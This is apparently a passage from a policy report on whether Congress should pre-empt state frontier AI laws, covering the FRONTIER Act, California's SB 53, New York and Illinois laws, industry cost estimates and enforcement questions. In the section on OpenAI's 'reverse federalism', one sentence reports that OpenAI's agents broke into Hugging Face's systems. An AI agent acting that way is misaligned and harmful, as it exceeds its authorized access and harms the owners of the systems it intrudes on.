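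Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, as did four other House members, two from each party. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, criticized its pre-emption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic AI commission, including Representative Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft, warning that technology companies would use the pre-emption clause to challenge state laws in court.

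The draft preserved general civil rights laws and imposed new federal duties on developers, so some criticism of it was overstated. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". The same article understated the draft's reach when it reported that the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315, which Trahan's own office listed among the laws it would displace.

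If filed as a single bill, the 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors divided it into separate bills instead. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to Saxena, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules and the narrower pre-emption clause went into the FRONTIER Act, which has been mainly before the Energy and Commerce Committee since July 23.

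Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package. That week Representative Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Neither the hearing nor the vote appears to have taken place by the start of December.

### After the November 2026 elections

The Democrats' victory changed which kind of pre-emption has a chance of passing. About two weeks later, Trahan published the summary of her floor version of the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would also require more incident reporting, and would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models.

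The remaining opportunity to pass pre-emption this year is another defense authorization bill. The public push to add technology provisions to it has centered on chip exports to China, which both Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, want the final bill to restrict. Adding a pre-emption clause now would be difficult because it would reopen a dispute that its supporters lost over the previous year's defense bill.

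Incoming Democratic committee leaders have promised many investigations but have said little about pre-emption. Lau and colleagues' list of topics in the leaders' statements includes AI companies, chips, data centers and surveillance. Senator Maria Cantwell, who was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 and would normally be in line to lead it, helped Blackburn remove the moratorium. That suggests she would resist a broad ceiling but might not resist a floor.

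Party leaders haven't settled who will handle AI legislation either. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some future committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel to protect their authority. On December 1, Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Schumer has not taken a public position.

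Trump will still control the Justice Department and the FTC, so he can keep challenging state laws without new legislation. He will face more resistance from the states, because Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and the attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

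## The arguments for and against displacing state law

The argument over who should regulate frontier AI predates these federal bills. In August 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, OpenAI and several of the state's members of Congress said the federal government should handle the issues the bill covered. Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered that Congress wasn't dealing with them. Both sides still make much the same arguments, but two years of experience have strengthened some and weakened others.

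### The letters of August 2024

Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She objected that SB 1047 would base legal duties on tests and federal guidance that did not exist yet, and warned that companies might withhold models from California, as Meta had just done in Europe.

Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, then asked Newsom to veto the bill. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024).

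Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo made the most direct case for federal control in an August 19 letter to the speaker of the state Assembly. They had fought in Congress to protect California's privacy laws and its special status under the Clean Air Act from pre-emption. But they argued that states should defer to Congress when "the federal interest is substantial", and that SB 1047's subjects met that test (House Science Committee Democrats).

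Two days later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent Wiener a similar argument. OpenAI (2024) proposed leaving chemical, biological and nuclear risks to federal agencies, and subjects such as hiring bias and deepfakes to state legislatures. Kwon compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates. The comparison gives his argument little support, because the Communications Act of 1934 left telephone service within a state to state regulators, and internet companies follow state privacy laws because Congress has never passed a general privacy law.

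Wiener agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this", but pointed out that it "has not done so" (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). He had already told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks (Wiener, 2024, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*).

After the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). Kwon's letter had cited President Biden's executive order on AI and a Senate bill to give the federal AI testing institute a firmer legal basis. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the bill died when that Congress ended. Scott Peters, one of the eight who asked for the veto, now supports the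 FRONTIER Act, which is consistent with his earlier position. But more than two years after the letters, states still have no federal law to defer to.

### What CCIA's $600 billion measures

The most common argument for national rules is that different state rules are expensive, because companies have to find out what each state requires, change their products to match, and sometimes stay out of a state. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, says smaller businesses suffer most. He also says the real question is whether the country has a harmonized approach, and that "preemption for its own sake" isn't the goal (Keith).

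CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that pre-emption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He phases that gain in over ten years, which adds about $3.2 trillion to output, and assumes that the Treasury collects 17.3% of that extra output.

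However, Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of pre-emption. Wagener's table labels the larger economy "with federal preemption" and compares it with the standard budget baseline, which attributes all the growth to pre-emption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP if states kept their laws, although Wagener claims only that adoption would "likely slow significantly".

The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts, for which his assumptions are more modest: workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and pre-emption raises adoption by 20%, so contractors become 3% more productive and pass on the savings. If pre-emption also raised adoption by 20% in the rest of the economy, tax revenue without pre-emption would be about $468 billion instead of $561 billion. Pre-emption would then add about $94 billion in taxes, and the total would be $133 billion, less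 than a quarter of the headline figure.

Even that depends on the 20%, for which Wagener gives no evidence. He also takes it to mean a fifth of all the contractors' workers. If 40% of them already used AI and that number rose by a fifth, only another 8% of all the workers would start using it, and the contract savings would be about $16 billion.

Six months earlier he had estimated savings of up to $269 billion (CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025)). The contract savings were higher then, because he assumed that AI made workers 25% more productive. The tax revenue was only $204 billion, because he used a different growth forecast and did not compound the gains from year to year. The later total is higher, but not because of new evidence about state laws. CCIA has an interest in a large estimate because its members include Amazon, Apple, Meta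 and Google, according to CFO Dive, but the method is wrong regardless of that interest.

### What the bill counts include

CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using a better source, the National Conference of State Legislatures. But the count covers AI of every kind, and CCIA doesn't break it down by subject. The data was last updated on July 10, 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53 and five months before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so the 131 enacted laws apparently include neither. SB 315 came a year later. If both 2025 laws are added, frontier laws make up 2 of 133, or 1.5%.

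Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 1,134 bills concerned catastrophic risk. Legislators in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois introduced such bills that year. Even 20 of them would be less than 2% of the total.

Other figures in this debate also cover laws on matters other than catastrophic risk. Wiener told Lofgren that California's legislature had begun its 2024 session with more than 50 AI bills. The nine he listed besides SB 1047 dealt with matters such as deepfake pornography, election advertising and replicas of dead performers, and none dealt with catastrophic risk. Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked, ranging from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars (Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025)). Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites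 a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its AI Act. That act was about discrimination, and Colorado has since replaced it.

These numbers may support a national law on hiring software or chatbots. They are no reason to displace SB 53.

### How far the frontier laws really differ

The three frontier laws have almost identical definitions, and a developer can obey all of them by following the strictest version of each rule, because no state forbids what another requires. The developer would report incidents within 72 hours, although California allows 15 days for most of them. It would also write its framework in the detail New York requires, file ownership statements, and hire the auditor that Illinois will require from 2028.

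Schruers gives an example of a real conflict, in which one law requires a website to verify its users' ages and another restricts collecting the information needed to do so. But that conflict concerns children's safety online, and the FRONTIER Act would leave state laws protecting minors in place. His point about small businesses doesn't apply to the three frontier laws either, because their heavier duties all start at $500 million in revenue.

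The direct cost of complying with state frontier laws is therefore likely to be small. If all 50 states passed one, and eight developers each spent $10 million a year complying with each law, the total would be $4 billion a year, or $40 billion over a decade. That is about 1% of the extra output in CCIA's table. The actual cost of three nearly identical laws must be far lower.

Delaying a model's release could cost much more than paperwork. If ten states each required a different six-week test for biological misuse, and a developer could run only one test at a time, it would have to delay a new model by more than a year. No state has done anything like this, but New York's new office can write its own rules, and other states could create similar offices. Congress could deal with this by letting a federal agency choose the test methods, while leaving the rest of state law in place.

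### One state deciding for the whole country

A California law can determine how a company trains a model that Texans use, even though Texans cannot vote for California's legislators. Retraining a frontier model for each state would be prohibitively expensive, so one state's rule that applies before or during training in effect applies everywhere.

Wiener gave some of the best evidence for this objection while answering another one. When Lofgren warned that companies would leave California, he replied that moving wouldn't help them, because SB 1047 covered any developer doing business in the state. A company could avoid the bill only by giving up what he called the fifth largest economy in the world. That is a good answer to Lofgren's warning, but it also means that California would have been making national policy.

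States also have distorted incentives, because both the harm and the cost of preventing it fall partly on people in other states. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $40 million a year and prevents $100 million in expected harm across the country. California has about 12% of the population, so its residents get about $12 million of the benefit. If the developer is based there and its costs fall mostly on Californians, a legislature that considered only its own residents would reject the safeguard, even though the national benefit exceeds the cost. Illinois has about 4% of the population and none of the leading developers. Its residents would gain about $4 million at almost no cost, and they would still gain if the safeguard cost $400 million, four times the harm it would prevent.

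The most serious argument for national rules is that only Congress represents everyone who would pay for them and everyone at risk from AI. But this doesn't make every state law harmful. If Congress does nothing, people in other states share the benefits of California's precautions as well as the costs, and a disclosure law that costs developers little is unlikely to harm Texans.

The Clean Air Act, which Lofgren and Eshoo mentioned, lets California ask the federal government for permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the national ones. Other states can then adopt California's standards but can't write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. A similar compromise for AI would remove most of the patchwork while keeping one alternative to the federal standard. But that alternative would depend on federal permission, which can be withdrawn. In June 2025, President Trump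 signed resolutions canceling three of California's permissions.

### Expertise and secret information

Anyone testing whether a model can help build a weapon may need to know how such weapons work and which groups are trying to get them. Much of that information is classified. Kwon said the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies had the necessary knowledge. He also warned that states would compete with them for a small number of specialists.

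He was right about testing, because no state has anything comparable to the National Security Agency, which uses classified tests to decide which models qualify for the voluntary federal system. A state attorney general trying to prove in court that a model posed an "unreasonable risk", as SB 1047 would have required, might not be allowed to see the best evidence.

But the laws that states have passed don't require officials to test models. An attorney general doesn't need a security clearance to check whether a company published a safety framework or reported an incident on time. States can also rely on federal work where it exists. SB 53 lets a state agency accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to go further and treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with the federal testing center or joined Europe's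 code of practice, according to PYMNTS. A federal agreement would have been a poor substitute, because it may not require the company to publish anything.

Lofgren and Eshoo made a related point that has held up better. A California law can't stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model online, where Californians can download it. They thought federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons would do more good. Congress could add such controls, and only the federal government can negotiate with countries whose developers publish their weights, but neither step requires Congress to abolish state disclosure rules.

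### Competition with China

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that "overly burdensome state laws" could benefit China by holding back American companies (Fortune (2025)). The worry is partly about safety. If Chinese laboratories overtake American ones and publish their models' weights, attackers will get dangerous capabilities anyway, and American law will have little effect on those models' safeguards.

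The argument about Chinese competition concerns how much regulation there should be, and has very little bearing on whether Congress or the states should write it. A strict federal law would slow American developers as much as strict state laws would. The FRONTIER Act would require more of the largest companies than any state does, including government-licensed inspectors and assessments every six months. People whose main concern is Chinese competition should object to that Act too.

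So far, the federal government has interrupted American models more than the states have. The June export order took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, and later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of federal officials. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and no developer appears to have delayed a model because of it. A state release ban could have caused a delay, but no state has one.

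### Congress's record

Wiener's floppy-disk line is only a slight exaggeration. In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. But it has still not passed a general privacy law, and the moratorium would have displaced state AI laws without replacing them.

A new majority may not change this quickly. At a conference on December 1, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said he was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Alan Butler of EPIC, the privacy group, did not expect one to be signed in that time. Schruers expected some progress but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

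Congress's slowness is also a reason to be careful about what it passes. California's legislature approves hundreds of bills a year and can amend a law that stops working, whereas a federal law may stay unchanged for decades. Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime" in this field, so a permanent federal ceiling could keep outdated rules in place long after states would have replaced them.

### What the states can teach Congress

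Fiefia also calls the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis. The frontier laws fit that description reasonably well. New York built on SB 53, and Illinois then became the first state to require outside safety audits, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The FRONTIER Act in turn has SB 53's compute threshold, much of its definition of catastrophic risk, New York's 72-hour deadline and an audit like Illinois's.

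These experiments can provide only limited evidence. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to compare how many each law prevented. The experiments also lack a proper control group, because a developer that follows the strictest rules everywhere behaves the same way in a state with no law.

Legislators can still learn how the rules work in practice, such as whether incident reports arrive in time to be useful or whether auditors get the documents they need. The most important of these questions are about audits, and Illinois's audits don't begin until January 2028. If Congress displaces them with its own version in 2027, it will do so before finding out whether they work.

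### A second enforcer

A law has little effect if the officials responsible for enforcing it don't want to. The Commerce Department might be too lenient with a developer on good terms with the White House and too harsh with one that isn't. Most state attorneys general are elected separately, so a federal administration that ignores a violation can't make them ignore it too.

Tobacco is a precedent for states acting before Congress. State attorneys general began suing cigarette companies in 1994, and 46 states settled with the largest of them in 1998. Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

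Businesses answer that state officials can be political too. Wagener warns that one "hostile state attorney general" could freeze a whole category of AI tools in a state, and that the effect could spread if the state is too large to avoid. Developers may have to deal with 50 attorneys general, which raises the chance that at least one will be unreasonable.

Congress can keep a second enforcer without 50 sets of rules by letting states enforce the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act does this for any state attorney general who signs up to receive developers' reports. This is a sensible design, but it only protects against federal officials who refuse to sue. The Under Secretary of Commerce would still decide what safety frameworks have to contain, and if she set meaningless requirements, states could enforce only those. A federal floor would also protect against that, because it would let states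 write stronger rules of their own.

### When state law ends before federal law begins

Some supporters of pre-emption want it to take effect before federal rules are ready. In January 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, asked Congress to displace certain state AI laws for a limited period "while a durable national framework is developed". This would spare companies from adapting to state laws that Congress was about to replace. But once the state laws were displaced, companies that preferred no rules would have a strong incentive to delay the federal ones.

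The FRONTIER Act sets its own rules, but the same problem would arise on a smaller scale. States would probably lose the power to require safety frameworks as soon as the act became law, a year before it required large developers to publish them.

Congress could avoid a gap between state and federal duties by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins, and reviving it if a court blocks the federal one. This would place almost no extra burden on developers, since they already follow the state rules.

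### OpenAI's reverse federalism

OpenAI has changed its approach since Kwon's letter. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, it still asked for relief from state laws but acknowledged in a footnote that pre-emption "will require an act of Congress" (National Law Review). By July 2026 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, was praising the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common baseline. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws first and a national standard follows.

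OpenAI later endorsed more California bills, including one on AI-driven biological threats, according to Forkast. In 2024 OpenAI had used biological weapons as an example of something states should leave to the federal government. The endorsement came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which may have made opposition awkward.

If states copy one another, the patchwork argument is much weaker and Congress has less reason to displace state law. But reverse federalism also suits OpenAI. The laws it praises are mostly about disclosure, and once several large states have the same law, a state that wants a duty of care or a release ban looks like an outlier. OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois is some evidence that it will accept more than disclosure, but it hasn't faced another bill as demanding as SB 1047.

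### What Anthropic and advocacy groups would require first

Anthropic's June 2026 framework takes a stricter position on pre-emption than one might expect from a company the federal rules would cover. It says Congress should displace state law only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Pre-emption should then cover only the specific functions Congress has taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. Anthropic already does much of what it proposes, so strict national rules would cost it less than they would cost some of its competitors. That advantage is a reason to check the proposals on their merits, but it doesn't make the condition on pre-emption a bad one.

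Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks a federal copy of SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate". It argues that nobody would verify that companies kept their promises, and that a company could promise almost nothing. A developer that discovered a substantial catastrophic risk in its own model would have no duty to reduce it. The group also argues that the same text is riskier as a federal law than as a state one, because Congress would be slow to fix it. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it would make a "good national standard" but not the only one, and doesn't want legislators to treat the job as finished (Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026)).

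The table compares SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act with the main demands in the two documents.

| Demand | Made by | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Both | None required | Annual audits; independent verification organizations (IVOs) for the very largest developers |
| Minimum safety standards | Americans for Responsible Innovation | None | Minimum contents for frameworks; no fine for missing the IVO benchmark |
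| Rules an agency can update | Both | Agency can only recommend changes | Partly; the agency can't lower the compute threshold |
| Emergency powers | Americans for Responsible Innovation | None | Stop orders for imminent risks |
| Power to block a model over a significant risk that isn't imminent | Anthropic, as one option | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Anthropic | Yes | None |
| Penalties that grow with revenue | Anthropic | No; up to $1 million per violation | No; up to $1 million a day for breaking a framework |

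The FRONTIER Act at least partly answers most of Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaints about SB 53. But its lack of whistleblower protection is enough on its own to fail Anthropic's condition. By that standard, the July text does not justify a ceiling, and Trahan's floor would be safer until Congress fills the gaps.

State attorneys general have opposed pre-emption more flatly. Forty of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress against the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and 36 wrote again that November, when Republicans were trying to add pre-emption to the defense bill. Those proposals offered little or nothing in place of state law, so the letters don't show that the same officials would reject a strong federal act they could help enforce. Fiefia, a Republican, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes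 and fraud for the states. Kwon proposed a similar division in 2024.

It is less clear what the technology industry would accept. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in July praising the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would subject the industry to national rules without giving it the uniformity it wanted in return.

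### Whether pre-emption should reach damages claims

Developers could make a respectable case for displacing damages claims along with state regulations. A jury that awards $5 billion because a company tested for only two weeks has in effect required longer tests across the country, and unlike a regulator, it has looked at only one disaster. Another jury might reject the same claim. A company that has satisfied federal inspectors might reasonably object to a jury in one county overruling them.

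But damages suits create less of a patchwork than regulations do. The basic standard, reasonable care, is similar in every state, and a developer that meets a demanding version of it doesn't have to change its model for each state. A verdict also leaves the company to decide how to be more careful. Damages suits can compensate victims, which no regulation in the FRONTIER Act would do. Without a negligence claim, the families in the airport attack described earlier would get no compensation.

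Congress has sometimes given victims another way to get compensation when it limited their right to sue. In 1986 it restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers and set up a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, that pays injured people without requiring them to prove negligence. A similar fund for AI would have to be enormous to cover a catastrophe, and none of the bills now before Congress would create one.

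Broad pre-emption clauses can also block lawsuits that their sponsors never mention. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, warned that the moratorium would have blocked suits over wrongful death, fraud and medical misdiagnosis. That was probably too confident, because the House version exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology. But a developer could have argued that a court was treating AI differently. The drafting was also careless elsewhere. The Center for American Progress (2025) points out that Senator Cruz's first version dropped even the House's exemption for criminal laws.

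Anthropic's framework answers this most clearly. It would leave state statutory and common-law claims alone, and complying with the federal rules would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption in its favor. Ruling out every presumption may go too far, since a limited one could reward a company for submitting to a serious inspection. But Anthropic is right that state claims should survive. Federal inspectors can miss a danger, and under the FRONTIER Act's benchmark they could approve a very useful model that lacked a cheap safeguard. Only a negligence suit would then require someone to ask why the safeguard was missing, so Congress should explicitly preserve those suits, even if it displaces every state rule on disclosure and audits.
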